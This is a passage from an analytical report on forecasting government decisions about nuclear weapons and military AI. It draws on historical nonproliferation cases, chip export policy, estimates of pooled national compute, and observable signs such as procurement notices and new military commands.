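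A count of India's facilities would have given almost the same result in February 1998 as in June, with the same reactors, plutonium plant and test site. It would have correctly shown that India could test at short notice, as it had been able to for 24 years. The new information in March was political. Manifesto promises are weak evidence, since parties often break them, but the embassy's files already contained Vajpayee's question from 1996. Together, the promise and the question were good reasons to raise the probability of a test before any new photograph of Pokhran arrived.

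### South Africa and Libya give up their programs

South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, told parliament in March 1993 that the country had built six nuclear bombs and then destroyed them (De Klerk, 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). He said the government decided in 1974 to develop a small deterrent because it feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa. The government planned to build seven bombs and, if the country came under serious threat, to reveal them privately to a major power such as the United States in the hope that it would intervene.

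US intelligence knew about South Africa's enrichment plant but knew little about its bombs. In 1977 Soviet and American satellites spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and South Africa abandoned it under pressure from both countries. An American assessment that year, which drew on knowledge of the country's leaders as well as its technology, correctly judged that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent one. But *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) shows that in the 1980s the United States did not know how far the work had progressed, even after South Africa had begun producing weapons.

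The program was easy to overlook. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *PPNN Workshop, Zimbabwe, April 2-4, 1993* (1993), a South African account of the program, puts its staff at about 400 at any one time. The enrichment plant also served a civilian purpose by making fuel for a research reactor when other countries refused to supply any.

De Klerk took office in September 1989 and decided within about two months to close the plant and dismantle the bombs. He came from the same party as his predecessor, so even a correct forecast of which party would govern would not have predicted this decision. In his speech, he gave foreign reasons for it: Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs had become an obstacle to better relations with other countries. Kelley (2023) adds in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa was also changing radically at home. The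 country finished dismantling the bombs in early July 1991, just before it joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

South Africa then declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium that it had never reported. A facility count would therefore have shown more bomb material in late 1991, when the country had no bombs, than in 1989, when it had six. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of this uranium and has used it to produce medical isotopes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors the material through safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

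Outsiders also took a long time to be sure of the change. De Klerk revealed the bombs more than three years after deciding to destroy them, and by then South Africa had destroyed most of the records. In September 1993 the IAEA found that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the pilot plant could have made, but American agencies disagreed about whether South Africa had declared everything. According to Richelson, no evidence of deception has emerged since. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, reports that the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

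Libya gave up its nuclear program in late 2003. Kelley attributes this to the American invasion of Iraq that year, although Libya had also been trying for years to end its isolation. Western agencies had followed its purchases from A. Q. Khan's network but were surprised that it also had drawings and instructions for a bomb. Other governments trusted Libya much less than they trusted South Africa, so its nuclear materials were taken out of the country, even a storage cylinder of uranium gas. Counting facilities would have revealed the end of Libya's program, because Libya lost its capacity along with its intent, but not the end of South Africa's, because South Africa kept much of its capacity.

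### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, along with missiles, bombers and many shorter-range weapons. Measured by the weapons on its territory, Ukraine became the world's third-largest nuclear power without building anything new. But the codes needed to launch the missiles stayed in Moscow, so Ukraine could fire almost none of the weapons.

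A forecast depended mainly on whether Ukraine could gain control of the warheads it possessed. Ukraine had skilled engineers and had built missiles for the Soviet Union, so it might eventually have found a way around the codes. But it had no plants to produce material for new warheads, and old ones need regular maintenance. Forecasters could not tell from the number of warheads how long gaining control would take, or whether Ukraine's leaders would try.

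Ukraine chose to bargain. It had sent its shorter-range nuclear weapons to Russia by mid-1992, and in January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to give up the rest in return for reactor fuel, help with the costs and security assurances. The last warheads left in June 1996. Kelley describes Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as having given up their arsenals voluntarily, which is fair if "voluntarily" allows for Ukraine's two years of hard negotiation and desperate need for money.

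A collapse can also leave material poorly guarded. In 1994 the United States secretly flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, where security was poor, according to Kelley. An inventory of the warehouse would have been the same in 1990, when the Soviet Union controlled it, but the uranium was much more likely to be stolen by 1994.

If a state broke up, the same question would arise about who controlled its chips. A data center might be in one new country, its engineers in another, and its passwords held by a company abroad. Analysts would have to estimate chips, engineers and access separately, and chips that nobody could operate would add nothing to either country's capacity.

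### Iraq's crash program

Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in secret for years when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. With a coalition gathering against it, Iraq could not wait for those efforts to succeed. Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programs, ordered engineers to take highly enriched uranium from the fuel of two research reactors that France and the Soviet Union had supplied, and build one bomb with it by about April 1991.

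IAEA inspectors checked this fuel regularly. When they visited in November 1990, after the order, they found all of it in place. Their count was correct, but Iraq had already decided to put the fuel to a different use. Coalition bombing stopped the work in January 1991, and Iraq revealed the plan only in August 1995, after Kamel defected.

According to Kelley, the IAEA also did not know that a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim was making refined uranium ore on a large scale, though the United States did. But the crash program relied on a stock that everyone classed as civilian, which already held enough uranium for a bomb, rather than on hidden plants. Even an accurate estimate of how long Iraq would take to enrich its own uranium could therefore have given far too long a breakout time. Iraq would probably have missed its April date, because it still had a lot of work to do on the bomb itself.

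A government could redirect AI chips more easily than reactor fuel. Iraq would have had to cut up the fuel and extract the uranium chemically, while a cluster that serves online shoppers could train a military model with little physical change. Training would still take weeks or months, plus time for experiments beforehand. An estimate of what a frightened government could do should therefore start from every suitable cluster in the country. That starting point doesn't suit an estimate of what the government is likely to do in a quiet year.

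### Iran's halt in 2003

In 2005, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In their 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, they judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003. If the later judgment was right, the agencies had missed the halt for years.

Iran's equipment was a misleading guide to its weapons work. Iran suspended uranium enrichment for a time after 2003, but resumed it in 2006 and had about 3,000 centrifuges running or installed by November 2007. The number of centrifuges rose steeply while the agencies believed that nobody in Iran was designing a bomb. They thought Iran had stopped the design work mainly because of international pressure after the exposure of its secret nuclear work.

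The word "program" in the 2007 estimate covered work on the bomb and secret work on uranium, but not the declared enrichment plants. Critics reasonably objected that this made the headline too reassuring, because producing the uranium usually takes longer than designing a simple bomb. A country that pauses the design work and keeps adding centrifuges may lose little time. The estimate also said that Iran could probably make enough uranium for a bomb sometime between 2010 and 2015.

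Later evidence supports the judgment that Iran changed course. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and only scattered activities afterward. Analysts estimating a national AI program could face the same situation if a defense ministry canceled a project while the data center it had planned to use kept growing for commercial customers.

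### Changes in the supply of chips

AI policy has changed suddenly several times in recent years. Most of these changes affected how many chips someone could get rather than how the chips were used.

Nvidia's H20 chip is the best example of sudden political change. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July, Nvidia announced that the government would grant licenses. Chinese officials then raised doubts about the chip's security and urged companies not to buy it, so sales stayed low even with American permission. In December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department set the terms for those sales.

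An analyst could handle all of this by changing the supply forecast. The H20s China had bought were only 8% of ChinaTalk's total for Chinese firms, so even a permanent ban would have changed the national figure by less than the uncertainty about smuggling. The H200 makes a bigger difference because its rated speed is the same as an H100's, so one H200 adds as much to the count as 6.7 H20s. But American permission only caps legal sales, and an analyst who assumed that China would buy everything on offer would have been wrong in August 2025.

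The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing affects a larger share of the total. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a license requirement for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. On ChinaTalk's figures, losing everything they rent abroad would cut the compute available to Chinese firms by more than a third, but a count of chips by location would not change.

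The H20 reversals and the rental rule are ordinary policy swings, though the rental rule is a large one. Analysts can account for them by revising the chip count, or by keeping two counts, one for open trade and one for closed trade. Neither the reversals nor the rule shows that China's government has decided to use its chips for something new.

### The withdrawal of two models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The company's chips did not change during that time. A forecast that the models would be in public use on June 20 would have been wrong, even if it was based on an accurate count of those chips.

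This was a true discontinuity, though it lasted only 19 days. The government suddenly changed what a company could deploy while its stock of chips stayed the same, much as Iran's leaders stopped bomb design but kept their equipment. Nobody put the chips to a new use. The interruption itself hardly matters for a three-year forecast. It matters more that Washington showed it could stop a deployment almost immediately, using a legal tool that most analysts associated with hardware shipments.

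The case also shows why forecasters need to word dates carefully. The forecasts "Anthropic will deploy the model during 2026" and "the model will be available throughout 2026" would have received opposite scores.

### If a government pooled its country's chips

The clearest example of a sudden change in AI would be a government taking compute from many companies and assigning it to one project. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated what such a program could achieve, but did not predict that it would happen.

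They estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. The second figure follows from the first. If pooling multiplies the compute of the largest project by k, and the compute in frontier training runs grows by a factor of g each year, the time gained is:

t = log k / log g

With k between 4 and 5 and McGuire's growth rate of 4.2, t is between 0.97 and 1.12 years.

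Newer figures lead to a similar estimate. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five leading American developers together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. Pooling the five would gain the project about ten months. If the project could also take every other AI chip in the United States, it would have roughly 14 million H100e, or eight times OpenAI's compute, which would bring the gain to about a year and a half. But it would have to shut down the cloud services that much of the economy uses.

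Berg and Ho's larger scenario adds new money on the scale of the Apollo program, which at its peak took about 0.8% of American economic output, equivalent to $244 billion a year today. They found that this spending, in line with the trend in Nvidia's sales, could give one project the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. About two years ahead of the existing trend, that would allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took.

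Berg and Ho calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and judged that the government could find it by giving the project priority over other users. This may be too optimistic, because they assumed that the chips would run at 40% utilization, but chips still draw power while they wait for one another, so the project might need considerably more. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that a laboratory can't safely jump to a run hundreds of times larger than its last without intermediate tests, which take time.

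The same formula suggests that a country with many small developers could gain more from pooling. If the largest Chinese developer used a tenth of the compute inside China (an invented figure), pooling would give it ten times as much compute, a gain of about 1.6 years. In practice the gain would be smaller, because Huawei and Nvidia chips don't work well together in one training run.

If a government took control of its country's AI developers and pooled their chips, the national chip count would stay the same, but the limit on what the country's best project could do would be several times higher. An estimate should therefore give both the capacity the largest existing developer can use now and the capacity the government could assemble if it took control.

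### The case for expecting continuity

Breaks like these are memorable partly because they are unusual. A forecaster who predicted every January from 1975 to 1998 that India would not test a nuclear device that year would have been right 23 times out of 24. One who expected each new government to change course would have raised many false alarms. The five cases above were also easy to choose in hindsight, and for each of them there were many countries where leaders changed and nuclear policy did not.

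Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, provide a rare test of how well people foresee such changes many years ahead. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to judge about 20 nuclear candidates each time. The question was how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power, and to prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether various countries would lose territory to a secession or have their borders redrawn. The last answers came due in 2022. The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better:

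| Forecast | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| "No change" every time | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| The true rate of change for every country | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

In forecasting which countries would have nuclear weapons, specialists did no better over five years than someone who always predicted no change, but much better over 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired the weapons in that time and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. They even beat the forecast in the last row of the table, which uses the actual frequency of change, a number nobody could have known in advance.

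Specialists seem to have forecast the spread of nuclear weapons successfully by considering both capacity and politics. In 1997, one forecaster explained that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. He or she thought that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

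On questions about borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, and both groups gave probabilities that were too low on average. Accuracy also fell with time about two and a half times as fast as it did on questions about nuclear weapons. A coup or the breakup of a state is probably more like a border change than a long nuclear program, which leaves traces for years. If so, a regional expert's confidence that a government will survive deserves less weight than a nuclear expert's view of which countries want nuclear weapons.

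The study is small. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 described themselves as nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. Nearly two-thirds of the answers were zero, partly because the scale had no step between 0 and 10%. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance. The results show that long-range political forecasts can have some value, but not that forecasts about AI, where policy can change within weeks, would do as well.

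Continuity also benefits from the way scoring works. Suppose one of 20 countries goes nuclear and a forecaster gave all 20 a probability of zero. The Brier score is 1/20, or 0.05, which looks excellent even though the forecaster missed the only event that mattered. The score also barely separates a forecaster who gave that event 1% from one who gave it 10%:

| Probability given to an event that happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score, −ln(p) |
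|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |

Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for rare disasters because it punishes false confidence much more heavily.

An analyst making an AI estimate for the next year or two can therefore reasonably start by assuming that a government will keep using its chips as it does now. In a longer forecast, the small chance of a break each year adds up. Assuming continuity works poorly for supply, since the rules on what China could buy or rent changed at least four times between April 2025 and November 2026. Analysts should routinely widen the range for supply, but change the forecast of use only for a specific reason.

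### Forecasts for more than one future

An analyst can allow for a break without predicting it by giving a separate probability for each political outcome. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters in 1997. One thinks North Korea's government has a 20% chance of surviving for ten years and, if it does, a 90% chance of becoming a nuclear power. The other reverses the two numbers. Both arrive at the same overall probability:

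0.2 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

A report that gave only the 18% would hide how much the two forecasters disagree. Once it became clear that the government would survive, the first forecaster should have raised their estimate to 90% and the second only to 20%.

The same method would have helped with India. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the 1998 election an analyst had given the BJP an even chance of leading the next government, and put the chance of a nuclear test within a year at 40% under the BJP and 4% under anyone else. The overall probability would have been 22%, rising to 40% on the day Vajpayee took office. The analyst would then have had to report the higher figure or explain what had changed since the election.

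For AI, the government might leave private clusters to their owners in one branch and take control of them in the other. The chip count would be the same in both. The analyst would estimate the probability that the state will train and deploy the system in each branch, and name the event, such as an emergency law or a change of president, that would move the forecast from one branch to the other.

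## Signs that a government has decided to build or deploy

A forecast that sets out different political scenarios helps only if the analyst can tell which scenario is unfolding, and chip counts are of little use for that. But a government that decides to build or use a system has to put someone in charge, pay suppliers, find staff and train operators, and outsiders can often notice these steps without the state's consent.

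| Sign | What it would show | Innocent explanation | How hard to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| New command or reporting line | Leaders want someone to answer for using the system | Rivalry between services, or a minister's wish to look modern | Easy to announce, harder once it needs officers and money |
| Budgets and purchase notices | An office wants the system and expects to pay | A cheap trial | Easy for one notice, hard for thousands |
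| Researchers moved or barred from travel | The state needs them, or fears what they might reveal | Companies guarding trade secrets | Fairly hard, since colleagues notice |
| Sudden silence in publications | Someone has made the work secret | Commercial secrecy, or a change of topic | Easy, but few would think of it |
| Exercises and operator training | Units expect to use the system | Testing, or a show for a rival | Hard, because it takes crews, equipment and months |
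| Doctrine | How officers imagine using it | Officers copying foreign armies or flattering a leader | Very easy |
| Compute assigned to military users | The project has what it needs to start | Payroll, logistics or medical records | Expensive to fake, easy to hide |

How a government assigns compute is the most direct of these signs, but outsiders rarely see it. They see speeches and doctrine all the time, which a government can produce with almost no money or effort.

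### A command with a deadline

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the US military's scattered drone work under one headquarters. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) and *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) covered the same speech. An analyst relying on headlines would have recorded a new command from the first and a proposal from the second. The second headline was accurate, because Congress must authorize a new combatant command.

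The plan became more specific on November 30, in a one-page memo to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists its dates:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| December 31, 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers |
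| January 7, 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Reach "initial operational capability", a first usable form |

The memo is stronger evidence of intent than the speech. Owen West and a co-author wrote it for the people who have to carry it out, and outsiders can check whether those people meet the later dates. West took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to lead the project. Under the memo's fallback plan, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress passes no law. That suggests Hegseth means to go ahead with or without a law, although a successor could withdraw delegated powers more easily than Congress could repeal a statute.

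In early December the command still had no commander or legal basis, and creating a headquarters doesn't give US forces any new weapons. An analyst in Beijing estimating whether US forces would regularly use large drone swarms by 2028 should have raised the probability a little after the speech and more after the memo. The next real evidence would be robotics specialists starting their training. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service is also to set up a component command. If they do, many officers' careers will depend on the new structure, which will make it harder to reverse.

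### Requests, contracts and use in China

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many purchases openly because it wants bids from companies that have never worked for it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from 2023 and 2024. One described a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to detect US ships and submarines or to predict social unrest from news and social media.

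The requests are good evidence of what offices in the PLA want, but not of what the PLA uses. Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell whether any request led to a working system that the PLA adopted. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver, which suggests they were for trials. None was for a major weapons system.

Contracts are a step closer to use. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, counted 2,857 award notices from the same two years. Of these, 2,090 gave a price, and the prices came to $535.5 million in total:

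$535.5 million ÷ 2,090 ≈ $256,000 per contract

An average contract would buy 14 H100e at about $18,000 each, the price implied by the Supermicro smuggling case. If the PLA had spent the whole sum on chips, it would have about 30,000 H100e, less than 2% of the total in China at the end of 2025. The public contracts are therefore too small to account for a large military training cluster, but the PLA could still have access to one, because classified contracts are missing from the data and it could borrow a company's cluster without buying chips.

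The PLA published 1,039 award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a rise of 20%, though McFaul and colleagues report 16%. The value of the awards rose by 12.5%. This steady growth looks more like an existing policy continuing than a new decision.

By 2025 some notices named a particular model. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. They also found some actual use. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on two Chinese fighter jets, said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. But Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent", and PLA experts disagree about how far it should go. Researchers at the army's artillery and air defense academy found DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones,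 while the more compact V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

News coverage can misreport a request as a deployment. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes one of the report's main pieces of evidence, a July 10 notice that specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practice attacking and defending computer systems. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used the model. By the next day, ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reported that the PLA was "actively using" DeepSeek in its exercises.

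The same records contain the best public evidence of military compute. In January 2026 the PLA looked for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. Probasco and colleagues found requests for Nvidia and AMD chips. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post (2025), Cheung saw more contractors claiming to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters found PLA affiliates using Huawei chips but could not verify all the tenders. None of these sources gives a total, so an analyst can tell that the PLA has some chips for language models but not whether it has hundreds or tens of thousands.

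### People, exercises and doctrine

Moving a scientist who is already doing something useful means giving up that work, so it is a fairly good sign that a government has decided to build or deploy, though the reason is often unclear. In 2025 journalists reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. The state may have wanted to protect a national asset, but a company worried about rivals poaching its staff might do the same. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and Zhipu. Nobody outside knows what the visitors discussed, and they may have come to ask about a product that the PLA had already tried to buy for an office network in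 2024.

Exercises show that crews and equipment exist. On January 17, 2026, a Chinese WZ-7 surveillance drone flew for four minutes over Pratas Island, which Taiwan controls. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes the flight and an operation in which the PLA faked transponder signals, and says analysts saw both as rehearsals for a conflict. The flight is firm evidence that the PLA operates the drone, but it doesn't show how much of the flying a computer did. The fake signals show that exercises can include deception.

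A parade is much weaker evidence, because it requires only a few examples of each weapon and spectators can't tell whether they work. At its Victory Day parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft. QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) interprets the display as a message about how the PLA intends to fight, which may be right.

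Doctrine is the easiest sign to collect. RAND (2026) describes "intelligentization", the integration of AI into military operations, as one of Xi Jinping's top priorities for the PLA. The PLA's newspaper has also promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep this promise. The purchasing record partly supports that doubt. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for systems that help commanders decide, and they think the PLA wants these partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgment. Such systems still leave the commander in charge, so the requests don't contradict the newspaper outright. If the two ever conflict, the requests should count for more, because the PLA pays for what it orders.

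Chinese officers also write about their army's weaknesses. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined 59 articles by Chinese defense experts from 2020 to 2022. Many of these experts worried that the PLA was behind the United States in fielding AI. Officers who want a larger budget have a motive to say this, but the articles are still a useful correction to speeches that present a stated priority as a working system.

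### The missing papers of 1942

The best-known case of detecting a secret program from a lack of publications involves the American atomic bomb. Until about 1940, physicists published freely on fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that makes a bomb possible. In February 1941, Maslov (1941) could still cite recent papers, most of them from abroad, to support his proposal for military work on atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*.

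Georgy Flerov knew the research on uranium well. He and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause, according to the Nuclear Museum's biography of him. After Germany invaded, he trained as a military engineer but kept urging other physicists to resume work on uranium. In 1942, as a lieutenant, he found that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and had made their research secret, and he wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one too. The authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

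Flerov was right, and he did more than count papers. The war had taken many physicists away from their laboratories, which would have reduced publication in every branch of physics, but fission had been one of the most exciting topics in the field and had no commercial product for a company to protect. JF Ptak Science Books also quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as recalling that the complete lack of an American response to Flerov's own discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

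Flerov's letter usually gets too much credit for Stalin's decision to start a small program in late 1942 or early 1943. The archivists who published a letter from Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, attribute the decision to reports from Soviet spies as well as pressure from scientists. In that letter, Kurchatov still complained that the state of the work was "completely unsatisfactory". The missing papers could suggest that a secret program existed, but the Soviets needed spies to learn its size, its method and when it would succeed.

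Flerov's recall was a sign of the Soviet decision. A German agent who noticed nuclear physicists leaving the front in the middle of a desperate war would have learned more about Stalin's plans than by counting Soviet laboratories.

### Silence when companies have secrets

When AI papers stop appearing today, the reason is usually a business decision. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee in April 2026 that American AI companies share less of their most advanced findings as the cost of computing has grown. When every leading American laboratory keeps its best methods to itself, one more unpublished method is hardly evidence of a government program.

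Chinese developers have been more open, so their silence would be somewhat more informative. Many of them release their models' weights along with detailed technical reports. But they too need income, and the House committees found that they had begun to make money from their open models. A Chinese company that stopped publishing in 2027 might therefore have done so because it had paying customers. Diplomatic disputes can also make companies less open. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology firms refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress in July 2026, while Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models.

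Military researchers in China still publish a surprising amount. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which showed that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of American models. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* found designs for AI intelligence tools in PLA patent applications. The closest modern equivalent of Flerov's evidence would be a gap in this literature. For example, a military university that had published steadily on controlling drone swarms might stop, while still publishing on radar and logistics. Trade secrets wouldn't explain that well. If the same researchers also disappeared from conferences and stopped taking students, the most likely explanation would be that they had moved to secret work.

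Even that inference is weaker when documents could have disappeared for routine reasons, a problem Flerov did not face. Probasco and colleagues report that the purchase requests they studied are no longer online. The PLA may have removed them because foreigners were reading them, or the site may simply delete old notices. Without a record of how long notices normally stay up, an analyst can't tell which explanation is right, so the disappearance is very weak evidence of secrecy.

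### What China's leaders say they want

Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy rather than build artificial general intelligence. Chan's evidence includes the 2017 national plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative, which are meant to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about general intelligence. Chan also acknowledged that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defense, and compared the country's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project.

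The House Select Committee on China, which held the hearing, published a more alarming interpretation the same day. Its *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) argues that Beijing wants to control everything from chips to applications, partly to strengthen its military. CNAS (2026) takes a third position, that analysts should judge the danger by what Chinese systems can do as well as by how far they trail American ones. It finds that Chinese systems can already contribute to offensive cyber operations.

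Much of this disagreement is about emphasis. A government can want both AI in its hospitals and a chip supply that foreigners can't cut off, and the same factories would serve both aims. If Chan is right, Beijing should leave its chips spread over many companies and uses. Taking clusters away from several developers for one enormous training run would be strong evidence against Chan. Chips staying spread out would be weaker evidence in Chan's favor, because a shortage might keep them that way even if China's leaders wanted to build the most capable model in the world.

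A drone can recognize ships without a frontier model or a national plan to build one, so the argument over general intelligence matters less than it seems to a forecast about a particular weapon.

### Undecided leaders and deliberate deception

These signs can reveal a decision only if someone has made one, and often no one has. Thousands of small purchases may come from offices that each had some money and an idea, without Xi having decided anything. Military organizations also prepare options so that leaders can decide later. Even a correctly identified preparation can be a poor guide to the outcome, as in 1995, when India prepared a nuclear test but did not carry it out that year.

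Governments also lie, as India's did before its 1998 nuclear tests, but some kinds of evidence are much harder to fake than others. The PLA could easily publish a fake request for a drone controller. But 3,789 organizations bid for the contracts that McFaul and colleagues studied, and it is hard to imagine so many competing for work that didn't exist. Hiding purchases is easier than faking them, so a state that wants to deceive will usually leave the sensitive ones out of an otherwise accurate record.

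Leaders change their minds, so a forecast based on a correct reading of their intentions can still turn out wrong. Analysts can reduce this risk by dating each piece of evidence and checking what has happened since. For example, a 2023 purchase notice with a six-month deadline should have led to some trace of a delivery or a second order by now. If it hasn't, the project may have failed or moved to classified contracts.

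The people reading the signs can also make mistakes. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's intentions in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union under Carter and in Reagan's second term. Leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts, while intelligence agencies looked mainly at the adversary's military forces, which they were best organized to measure.

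Neither personal meetings nor weapons counts were reliably better for judging an adversary's intentions. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away believing Hitler would keep his word. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him, correctly, that Soviet aims were changing. American agencies that watched the still enormous Soviet arsenal took longer to accept this. An agency that employs many people to measure data centers will probably judge China's intentions by its data centers too. It would do better to assign some of those people to study purchase notices, training courses and personnel lists.

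### Steps that cost something

The usual reply to worries about deception is to look for actions that would make no sense unless the government meant them. Political scientists call these costly signals when a state sends them on purpose, but the logic works just as well for steps that a state would rather hide. A minister can give a speech about AI at no cost. Taking chips away from paying customers is a different matter. If 50,000 H100e would rent for $2 an hour each (an assumed price), using them for a secret project for a year means giving up:

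50,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $876 million

That is well over the value of all the priced contracts the PLA published in two years, and few governments would spend so much on a bluff. Steps that are hard to reverse are even stronger evidence of a decision. An army that has trained thousands of operators, changed its promotion rules and built its war plans around a system will probably use it, because abandoning it would hurt many influential people.

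The reply fails in several situations. A government may find deception worth a great deal of money, as the Allies did before the Normandy landings in 1944, when they gave an imaginary army fake camps, radio traffic and inflatable tanks. A large expense may also show only that a government wants the option of using a weapon, since it can spend years building one and still decide never to use it. A large computing cluster that pays for itself by serving shoppers is not costly evidence of anything military, because the government would have bought nothing extra. An outsider would see no sacrifice until the government took the cluster over.

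Small systems are the hardest to detect. At the same $2 an hour per GPU, training a billion-parameter model on a hundred H100s costs about $11,000, which a colonel could probably spend without higher approval.

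## What inspectors of an AI agreement would need to see

Outsiders can look for purchase notices, exercises and missing papers without a state's consent. An international agreement on AI could add inspectors with a right to enter data centers. The closest model is the IAEA, which has inspected nuclear sites since the 1960s. It changed its methods after 1991, when inspectors found that Iraq had a secret weapons program even though its records of declared nuclear material had been in order.

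### Correct and complete declarations

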